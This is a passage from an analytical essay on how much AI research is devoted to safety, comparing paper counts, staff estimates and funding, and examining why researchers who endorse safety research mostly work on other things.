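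Some of the increase may reflect a change in vocabulary. A model built in 2026 can recognize an abstract that mentions "jailbreaks" or "scalable oversight", but it might miss a 2019 paper that studied a similar problem using different terms. The change in vocabulary is unlikely to explain a rise from 101 papers to 370 in a single year. Language models had by then become a main subject of AI research, and people who had never worked on safety now had something to test.

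In 2022, when safety research made up 1% of papers at these conferences, 68% of the AI Impacts respondents already wanted it to have more priority. The largest rise in output came afterwards. By 2023 the share was about five times its 2019 level, so respondents that year who thought of priority as a share of AI research were asking for an increase from a higher base.

Other methods give different totals. To build its database, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known safety papers, collected everything that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out the papers on safety. This produced close to 4,000 papers, less than a tenth of ETO's 45,000. Following citations finds work from an established research community, whatever words it uses, but misses work on the same problems that doesn't cite that community.

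### The leading companies

The highest estimates cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) at a few leading institutions. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find papers on "safety and reliability" from January 2020 to March 2025. They counted 383 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 795 from six American universities.

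The denominators are less clear. Strauss and colleagues list 2,157 generative AI papers from the companies and 6,104 from the universities. These add up to 8,261, but the paper gives a total of 9,439. The difference is 1,178, the number of safety papers, so either the two smaller figures leave out the safety papers or the total includes them twice.

| | If the listed figures include safety papers | If they leave them out |
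|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 18% | 15% |
| Six universities | 13% | 12% |

These shares are high partly because the definition is broad, covering policy research, bias, and work that makes a model more reliable, before or after release. The set of papers also leaves out most of computer vision and robotics, and these companies employ many of the best-known safety teams.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found only 80 papers on the safe development of AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It counted a paper if the company had published it on its own website or if the first author worked there. Such rules greatly affect the total. In the 2026 conference count, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had at least one author on 107.

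None of these counts includes unpublished research, so they could overstate or understate the share of the companies' research that is about safety. Suppose a company completes 100 safety studies and 900 capabilities studies in a year. If it publishes 80 of the safety studies but only 320 of the capabilities studies, to avoid helping competitors, safety makes up 10% of its research but 20% of its papers. But Strauss and colleagues argue that companies also have reasons not to publicize findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators. They found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses.

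### People and money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists organizations that work on AI safety and estimates how many full-time staff each devotes to it. The totals are about 600 people in technical research, up from 300 in a 2022 estimate, and about 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 100. The technical list includes the nonprofit Apart Research twice, with 10 people and then 40, so the technical total is slightly too high.

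A bigger problem is that the list leaves people out. One reader, who does technical safety research at a university, pointed out that it actually counts people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. McAleese agreed that it would miss, for example, someone who works on language models and spends half their time on alignment.

McAleese's count probably leaves out many people. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers in their collection were all pure safety papers, about 16 times McAleese's figure for technical staff. But only 1,233 of them had written more than one such paper, so most were students, occasional contributors or newcomers. The number of AI safety researchers therefore depends on whether one paper is enough to count as one.

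Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's count of technical safety staff doubled, while the number of safety papers at the three big conferences increased more than fifteenfold. In the conference count, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had links to known safety organizations or funders, compared with only 150 of 954 from 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside these organizations.

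Estimates for the leading laboratories disagree even more. McAleese estimates that Anthropic has 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her rough tally comes to about 3.4% of staff across four laboratories, and her counts range from a reported two or three people at xAI to roughly 200 at OpenAI. Hiring alone cannot explain the gap between 15 and 200 for OpenAI. The larger number probably includes people who test products, enforce usage rules or write policy, work that does not usually lead to research papers.

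The share of spending that goes to safety is the hardest to estimate, because the leading companies do not publish what they spend on safety research. Any figure would have to include computing power as well as salaries. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. Because that amount was fixed, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

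For research outside the companies, acknowledgments in papers name the funders but not the amounts. Among safety papers at the three conferences, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, and no other philanthropic funder is credited in more than 10. A small travel grant counts the same as several years of salary, so these counts cannot show what share of research funding goes to safety either.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

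Anyone counting safety research has to decide how to classify dual-purpose work, which makes AI both safer and more capable. In the village with the water system, for example, an engineer might build a better model of where the water goes. The villagers could use the model to notice that the homes are running dry, and the system could use it to get more water to the crops.

Much of the safety research at the main conferences could be of this kind. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 count, 657 are about interpretability and 457 about alignment training. An engineer who understands why a model fails can often make it perform better, and alignment training can make a model easier to sell. Excluding both areas would lower the safety share for the whole period from 4.2% to 2.2%. That would be far too strict, since some of these papers surely do little for capability, but the two areas make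 up nearly half of the safety share.

The survey of research priorities by 53 specialists ran into the same difficulty. The area that ranked highest in *Expert Survey* was the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow. This could warn people before a model becomes able to help with a cyberattack, and it could also tell a company how large a model to train next. (The ranking itself is fragile, because only three people rated the area's importance.)

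Under AI Impacts' definition, dual-purpose work counts as safety research if safety is its main aim. This is sensible in principle, but a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts can't check whether the stated aim is the real one. Now that safety is a respected subject with its own funders, an author may emphasize a safety benefit that was an afterthought and that the same author might have left out ten years ago. ETO relies more on an article's subject, and under its guidelines, articles whose main evidence is benchmark gains are less likely to qualify. This excludes ordinary improvements in accuracy, but might also exclude a real safety method tested on a standard benchmark.

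A count could instead be based on results, including only research that makes systems safer than greater capability alone would. Roytburg and Miller cite a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", in which Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise along with models' general capabilities. A higher score on such a benchmark may only show that the model has become more capable. Counting by results comes closest to what people care about, but nobody could apply this standard to thousands of papers, and a paper's effect on safety may not be clear for years.

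Researchers disagree about whether dual-purpose work reduces risk overall. Its defenders can say that companies adopt it willingly because it improves their products, but may never deploy a safety method that makes a model worse. Stanford HAI cites studies that found such tradeoffs, in which gains in safety reduced accuracy and gains in privacy reduced fairness. Critics reply that training on human feedback helped turn language models into popular products, which brought in money and competition and left less time to solve the harder problems. Both arguments seem right about some projects, so it is most honest to report the safety share both with and without dual-purpose work.

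### Whether any count matches the survey's definition

None of these counts uses the definition that AI Impacts gave its respondents. The table compares how each treats three kinds of research.

| | Bias in AI models | Policy research | General gains in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | An example for half of respondents in 2023 | Included | Excluded |
| ETO | Included | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded |
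| Roytburg and Miller | Counted as ethics | Counted as ethics | Excluded |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Separate category | Included | Separate category |
| Strauss and colleagues | Included | Included | Included if they improve reliability |

As a result, nobody can tell whether respondents who asked for "more" had a realistic idea of the current level. The three imaginary respondents who disagreed about the safety share could now each support their belief with a published count. Ana (1%) could cite the narrow share at the three big conferences in 2022, Ben (5%) the combined share of safety and ethics at general and language conferences, and Chloe (15%) the count for the five companies' generative AI papers.

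Because of the mismatch, comparing the 70% who want safety research to have more priority with safety's share of papers also doesn't measure how far researchers fall short of their own opinions. One figure is a percentage of people and the other a percentage of papers, and they refer to different kinds of work. But support for safety research is still far more common than the research itself. Safety makes up no more than 9% of papers in any count of AI research in general or of the main conferences, even in counts that include ethics.

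A better comparison would not be expensive. A team could draw 1,000 papers at random from the six venues in the 2023 survey and have people sort them using the survey's definition of safety research. If 3% of all papers at those venues fit the definition, the estimate would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. The sorters would still have to guess the purpose of some papers, so AI Impacts could also ask its respondents what fraction of their own work in the past year fits the definition. That would measure support for safety research and effort on it in the same people, using the same definition.

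## Why researchers who endorse safety research do other work

Most AI researchers want more safety research and few of them do any, so a critic could accuse them of inconsistency:

1. Most AI researchers want more safety research.
2. Few of them do any.
3. Anyone who wants more of something should help to supply it.
4. Therefore most of these researchers do not mean what they say.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. Many smokers sincerely want to quit and believe they should, but keep smoking. Similarly, a researcher who ought to work on safety but doesn't may be weak-willed or stuck in a job, and still have answered the survey honestly.

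### Testing the premises

The safest premise is that most researchers want more safety research, since about 70% of respondents said so in 2019, 2022 and 2023. But they did not say how much more, and some might be satisfied if safety research grew from 2% of the field to 3%.

It is less certain that few researchers do any safety research, because the usual figure of about 2% is a share of papers, not of people. Suppose everyone writes ten papers in a career. If nobody specialized, and each paper had a 2% chance of being about safety, the share of researchers with at least one safety paper would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%. If all the safety papers came from specialists who wrote nothing else, the share would be 2%. The actual share is presumably somewhere in between. Some researchers also think they are already helping. When Gates asked interviewees whether they would work on alignment, a few said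 they already did, meaning that they worked on the safety of current systems.

The weakest premise is that people should help to supply whatever they want more of. Someone can want more nurses without training to be one. The rule would also produce far too much safety research. If 20 of 1,000 researchers work on safety and 700 of the others want more safety research, following the rule would bring the number working on it to 720.

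| Share of the field that should work on safety | Endorsers who must move | Endorsers who can stay put |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 680 |
| 10% | 80 | 620 |
| 30% | 280 | 420 |
| 72% | 700 | 0 |

If the 700 endorsers want to double safety's current share of the field, 20 of them must move to safety research, and the other 680 can stay where they are without contradicting themselves. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two safety researchers, suggested in 2022 that safety should probably make up more than 30% of machine learning research. Even reaching 30% would leave three in five endorsers in their present jobs. If all 700 moved to safety research, 72% of the field would work on it, which very few of them can have had in mind.

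A critic could instead apply a weaker rule, that people who want more of something should contribute a fair share. Twenty people's full-time work on safety, divided among 700 people, comes to 2.9% of each person's time, or about seven working days a year. An endorser could spend those days reviewing safety papers, advising a student interested in the subject, or testing their own model for dangerous behavior. This version of the charge is much harder to answer because the surveys did not ask about such contributions.

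The arithmetic also justifies individuals' choices more easily than the group's. If each of the 700 assumes that 20 others will move into safety research, nobody moves, though no one has been inconsistent. Some people evidently did move. The safety share of papers at the three largest machine learning conferences rose from 1% in 2022 to over 8% in 2026. Newcomers may account for much of that increase, and nobody has checked how many of the papers' authors came from other subjects.

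### What interviewees said about switching

Gates's interviews are the best evidence on how agreeing with an argument leads, or fails to lead, to acting on it. Of the 97 interviewees, 50 both responded to the alignment argument and said clearly whether they would work on alignment.

| Would you work on alignment? | Called the argument valid at some point | Never called it valid |
|---|---|---|
| Already do | 3 | 0 |
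| Interested, with reservations | 9 | 4 |
| No | 25 | 9 |
| Total | 37 | 13 |

When asked about alignment work, 68% of those who had accepted the argument said no, as did 69% of those who had not. On these figures, persuading researchers that the problem is real does almost nothing to recruit them, but the comparison probably understates the effect of persuasion. Gates tended not to ask interviewees who had rejected the arguments, so the 13 skeptics who were asked were probably more receptive than most.

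Interviewees who said no to working on alignment tended to feel that the problem was not theirs to address, because they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems first. Others felt too far from the forefront of alignment research to be a good fit. Almost all of those who were interested said they would need more knowledge of the problem, a more specific research question, or some incentive.

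Gates concluded in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that people may have interpreted the question more narrowly than intended, as asking whether they had enough freedom to take on an alignment project close to their existing research. If so, few of them were considering the complete change of career that the charge of inconsistency seems to require. This interpretation also suggests that a list of well-defined projects would recruit more people than another general argument about risk.

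### Whose job it is

AI Impacts asked researchers what society should prioritize, and a researcher can support more safety research without feeling obliged to do it. Similarly, a chemist may believe that governments should spend more on vaccines and feel no duty to become an immunologist. The interviewees who said that alignment was not their problem were also separating what society should prioritize from what they should work on themselves.

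The distinction between endorsing safety research and doing it is sound, but it can also be convenient, because a field's priorities can't improve if every researcher expects only others to change. When Gates asked interviewees what attitudes they would like their colleagues to have, 18 of the 41 who answered said colleagues should care more about ethics or safety.

A better defense is that some researchers would give up less than others by switching to alignment. Suppose a roboticist could write either four good robotics papers or one good alignment paper in the same time, while an interpretability specialist could write two good papers in either interpretability or alignment. For each alignment paper, the roboticist would give up four robotics papers and the specialist would give up one interpretability paper. A roboticist who sincerely wants more alignment research should therefore hope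 that the specialist switches first. This excuse can't cover everyone, since among any 700 endorsers there must be 20 who would give up the least by switching.

### The cost of changing subject

Research on other sciences suggests that switching fields is a large setback. Hill, Yin and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers moved from their earlier work. The further someone moved, the less impact the new work had, and this "pivot penalty" appeared in nearly every part of science. Selection may explain some of the penalty, because people whose research is going badly have more reason to leave it. Even so, a roboticist has good reason to expect their first alignment papers to be poor.

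Money can overcome researchers' reluctance to change topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond when a funder invites proposals on a chosen topic, and found that it took substantial funding to get a scientist to shift even slightly. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, scientists responded far more to invitations close to their existing work. Biomedical research depends on laboratories and equipment, so a programmer may need less money to change direction. But for most AI researchers, moving to alignment is a bigger change than the small shifts Myers studied.

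Lack of knowledge also makes safety research harder to take up. Field points out that experts in developing AI are not necessarily experts in making it safe, and that the more concerned participants in his survey knew slightly less about practical machine learning. So the most motivated people may have slightly less of the engineering skill that much safety work requires. In Gates's interviews, 37% of those who had heard of AI safety were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 10% of those who had not, but only about ten people in the second group answered the question.

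The difficulty of switching topics cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the field has recently changed direction. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that most machine learning researchers switched to deep learning, even though skill with the older, more mathematical methods transferred badly and many top researchers lost their lead. They switched because deep learning worked and because conferences and employers rewarded it. Researchers will apparently accept a large setback from switching when their careers depend on it.

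### Money, supervisors and papers

A researcher willing to move into alignment research still needs funding. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several partners launched a grant program for this research. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the applications. The program's total funding had by then reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

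At least 740 applications therefore went unfunded. Academics apply for whatever funding exists, so some of these proposals may have been weak, or ordinary research with a new label. Even so, the number of applications makes it hard to conclude that researchers are unwilling to work on alignment. The institute had planned to take applications for another round in the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely.

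Junior researchers have less freedom than these applicants. Hendrycks and Woodside estimate that a doctoral student at a leading American university costs about $100,000 a year and usually works on whatever the supervisor has grants for. The median student there leads only two papers at top conferences in five or six years. If changing subject means publishing one fewer, that student will have half as many to show an employer.

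*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a similar gap among people who already specialize in AI safety and ethics. The experts interviewed for it valued research with human participants but often didn't do it. They lacked time, money and suitable participants, and some had advisers who discouraged such work. One participant's interest in the social side of AI conflicted with an adviser's focus on the technology. There is little reason to doubt that these experts valued the research they didn't do, so a gap between valuing work and doing it is weak evidence of insincerity.

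Publication is another obstacle. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that machine learning advances through metrics, because a paper that raises a score on a known test is easy to write and judge. A researcher who improves an image classifier by two points has a result within a month, while one who makes a system less likely to resist shutdown may first have to invent a way to measure that and then persuade reviewers that the measure is sensible. The interviewees who asked for a specific research question probably had a difficulty like this in mind. The obstacle has shrunk since 2022, as the growing number of safety papers at the conferences shows.

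### Leaving it to others, or until later

Safety research is partly a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they contributed. Let *c* be what it costs a researcher to move into safety, *b* the benefit of that move to each person, and *N* the number of people who benefit. The move is worthwhile for the group if

*N* × *b* > *c*,

but it pays the researcher personally only if *b* > *c*. With a cost of 10, a benefit of 0.1 each and 1,000 beneficiaries, the group gains 100 for an outlay of 10, while the researcher gives up 10 and gets back 0.1.

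In this situation, a self-interested researcher will keep their current work but vote for society to fund more safety research, because public funding spreads the cost. It is then consistent for them to say that society should give safety research more priority. Someone who cared about the other 999 people would switch to safety research anyway, so this explanation implies a lack of generosity, but the survey answer would still be honest.

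Researchers may also keep doing other work because they believe that others are handling the problem. Many of Gates's interviewees expected companies, governments or society to have suitable regulations and safeguards in time. This belief explains why someone who thinks present efforts are enough doesn't switch to safety research. It fits the 70% less well, because a person who believes that others are doing enough has no reason to ask for more.

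Some researchers want the work done later. Respondents in 2023 split almost evenly on whether working on Russell's problem today was more or less valuable than other work. In Gates's interviews, interest in alignment work generally fell as the expected wait for AGI grew, which suggests that timing affects willingness to do it. The three interviewees already working on alignment all expected AGI within 50 years. None of the five who thought AGI would never arrive would consider alignment work, while 16 of the 45 who thought it would arrive were interested or already involved. Five people are too few to prove much, but the pattern is unsurprising.

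The belief that research done now has little value better explains why researchers who endorse safety work don't study alignment than why they don't work on safety in general. Safety also includes problems like bias and hacking, and a researcher who wants more work on those can hardly say it is too early to begin.

### Safety's standing in the field

Hendrycks and Woodside offered a more social explanation in 2022. "Safety and value alignment are generally toxic words, currently," they wrote. By their account, machine learning researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction, and earlier periods of disappointment with AI had made discussion of very general systems disreputable. Safety researchers had also produced few papers that the field admired, so colleagues saw them as complaining more than they contributed. The word "safety" was becoming more acceptable because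 of its association with respectable topics such as robustness and reliability.

A reader objected that AI Impacts' 2016 survey seemed to contradict this, since many respondents had agreed that Russell's argument pointed to an important problem. The reader asked whether a new survey would get different results, or whether the respondents had been inclined to agree with what they were shown.

Woodside, replying for himself, said that the remark rested mainly on Hendrycks's experience in the field. He argued that surveys do not always capture how people feel about a research area or the people in it. He also saw a considerable difference between agreeing that an argument points to an important problem and agreeing that researchers should be working now to avert an existential risk. He noted that over 60% of respondents to the survey's next question had rated the problem a low present concern.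 He added that the survey dated from 2016 and that Hendrycks's experience was more recent.

Woodside was right that the questions differ, and he chose a good figure. Later surveys have undercut his point about dates. AI Impacts' 2022 survey found more support than the 2016 one, and if his 60% combined the two lowest answers on present value, that share had halved to 30% by 2023. His own experience is also a limited basis for describing a whole field, particularly because he is a safety advocate and mostly sees how people react to safety advocates.

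Both accounts could still be accurate, because anonymous opinions and public reputations can differ. Suppose that 70% of a department privately want more safety research, but each has heard colleagues joke about killer robots and assumes that most of them look down on the field. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. The 18 interviewees who wanted their colleagues to care more about ethics or safety may have been in this position, since some of those colleagues presumably felt the same way. Reputation is a less convincing explanation now that about one in twelve papers at the main conferences is about safety.

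Hendrycks and Woodside also suggested that people who work on capabilities have an incentive to believe that there is no catastrophic risk, because otherwise they must feel guilty or make a great personal sacrifice to change subject. Some researchers surely do reason this way. But if they all did, most capabilities researchers would deny that safety needed more attention, and a majority of survey respondents say that it does. Respondents who say this and still do other work are at least not justifying their choice by denying the problem.

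### Cheap agreement

The critic's explanation is that respondents give up nothing by endorsing safety research in a survey. "More safety" sounds responsible, and people may endorse it as readily as they would cleaner air. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on whether insurers could help to regulate advanced AI, treats the 70% figure as a sign of "systemic underinvestment" in safety. That inference holds only if respondents meant their answers and had some idea of the current level of investment.

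Gates's follow-up provides some evidence that researchers may express interest in alignment without intending to act on it. Of the interviewees who replied to a later email, 7 of the 28 who had said they would not work on alignment reported some new action in their work, compared with none of the 11 who had expressed interest. A gap like this would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if interest made no difference, so it does not show that interested people are less likely to act, but it does suggest that politely expressing interest predicts very little about later action.

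Other evidence suggests that researchers' stated concern is sincere, or even understated. In the 2019 survey, 68% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research, and 59% accepted pre-publication review even though it burdens authors. If people endorsed safety research only because doing so required nothing of them, support for review should have been much lower. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has also claimed that executives and senior researchers phrase things "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately (The Washington Times, 2026). This is one man's account of private conversations, and it concerns the leading companies, not the whole field.

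### What employees of AI companies have done

Employees of the leading companies are a useful test case, because many have strong opinions about risk and all have an employer whose conduct they might influence. By now 1,386 of them have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

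The signers ask the US government to support the development of tools for pacing AI, but they do not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause." They want the option of one later. An employee could therefore sign and continue training larger models without breaking any promise.

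Signing is mostly endorsement, but it is worth more than an anonymous survey answer because the signers gave their names and a public list can change what other people are prepared to do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that AI companies might need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on, can lead people to speak up when each had stayed silent because they thought they were alone. The personal risk was modest, however, since an employee is unlikely to suffer for signing alongside their boss.

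Several signers, including Jan Leike and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, already work on safety, so signing adds to what they do. For a signer who works on capabilities, signing is more like answering the priority question, except that the signer is named and the answer is about what a government should do, rather than "society".

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. He considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

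Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He stayed at the company even though he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) mentions two current Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon, as well as earlier resignations over safety at both companies.

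Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but have drawn opposite conclusions about where to work, so we can't infer a researcher's beliefs from their job. Hubinger's choice also produces safety research, while a resignation like Coxon's removes one person from capabilities work but doesn't add to safety research unless that person takes it up.

Stanciuc describes the situation as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody believes they can stop alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI made a similar point in his comment on the July statement, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Governments reason the same way; in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says "We can't pause," on the grounds that China won't. But this explanation is also convenient for people who are paid well to stay. Fortune notes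 that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make some of their employees rich. And while competition explains why a company cannot easily slow down, it doesn't explain why one of its capabilities researchers could not ask to join the safety team.

The table compares these acts with signing a pledge to stop capabilities work if enough colleagues do the same, and with moving into safety research.

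| Act | Likely cost to the person | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "more" in an anonymous survey | None | None |
| Signing *Pacing the Frontier* | Small | Pressure on governments |
| Signing a conditional pledge | None unless enough others sign, then perhaps a job | A temporary halt to some capabilities work |
| Resigning and leaving the industry | Salary and career | Less capabilities work |
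| Moving into safety research | Time to retrain, and perhaps fewer papers | More safety research |

Only the last of these provides what the critic says endorsers should supply. The best-documented recent moves into safety research are among AISI's grantees. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who will use the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test whether a training method that Silverstein helped to develop makes a model's behavior easier to predict. All four are applying methods they already knew to a new subject, as the research on switching costs would predict. They were not typical conference authors, so their moves are weak evidence about the 70%.

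### Data that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations may apply to the same person. A doctoral student might think that alignment can wait, lack a supervisor who knows the subject, and worry about what a hiring committee would say. Researchers asked for their reasons in a survey would also give flattering answers, since few people will write that their concern was never very deep. It would be better to change one circumstance at a time and see who moves into safety research.

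| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Society should" is not "I should" | Ask endorsers who ought to do the extra work | Most name specialists or institutions |
| Skills | Offer paid safety projects at varying distances from a researcher's own work | Acceptance drops sharply with distance |
| Funding | Follow applicants who narrowly won or missed a grant | Only the winners do the research |
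| Leaving it to others | Offer a commitment that binds only if enough colleagues join | Many who would not act alone accept |
| Low present value | Ask in which decade the extra work should happen | Endorsers who stay put choose a later one |
| Reputation | Tell a random half that 70% of their peers want more safety research | That half becomes more willing to take part |
| Cheap agreement | Invite respondents to give up part of their survey payment for safety research | Few endorsers give anything |

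AI Impacts could run the last test almost immediately, because it already pays respondents $50. A respondent who keeps the money might still sincerely endorse safety research but think that governments should pay for it.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes something close to a test of researchers' commitment. Employees of seven leading AI companies would promise to stop working on capabilities for a set number of months if enough people at every company made the same promise. A website would verify the signers' employment and publish running totals, but keep the names secret unless the condition was met. A researcher who continues capabilities work only because stopping alone would be futile should be willing to sign, since the pledge takes effect only if enough others sign too.

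A refusal would be harder to interpret. The proposal itself lists reasons a worried employee might decline: they could lose their job, they might have no savings, and a foreign worker in the US who lost a sponsoring employer would have 60 days to find another. Some may also doubt that a short halt would achieve anything. For this reason, the proposal begins with a survey of what would stop people from signing. Because the pledge is about stopping capabilities work, even a successful one would show how much people will give up for safety but not whether they would do safety research themselves.

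AISI already has most of what it needs to test whether a lack of funding keeps researchers from doing alignment research. It could check two years later how many of the 60 projects it funded, and how many of the 41 it shortlisted but turned down, had produced alignment research. With groups of that size, only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance. If most of the unsuccessful applicants had done the work anyway, lack of money was not the obstacle.

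The most useful record for the field as a whole would link each respondent's answer on priority to the papers they publish over the next five years. AI Impacts releases its data anonymously, so it would need respondents' permission, and those who agreed might be the ones whose papers best match their answers.
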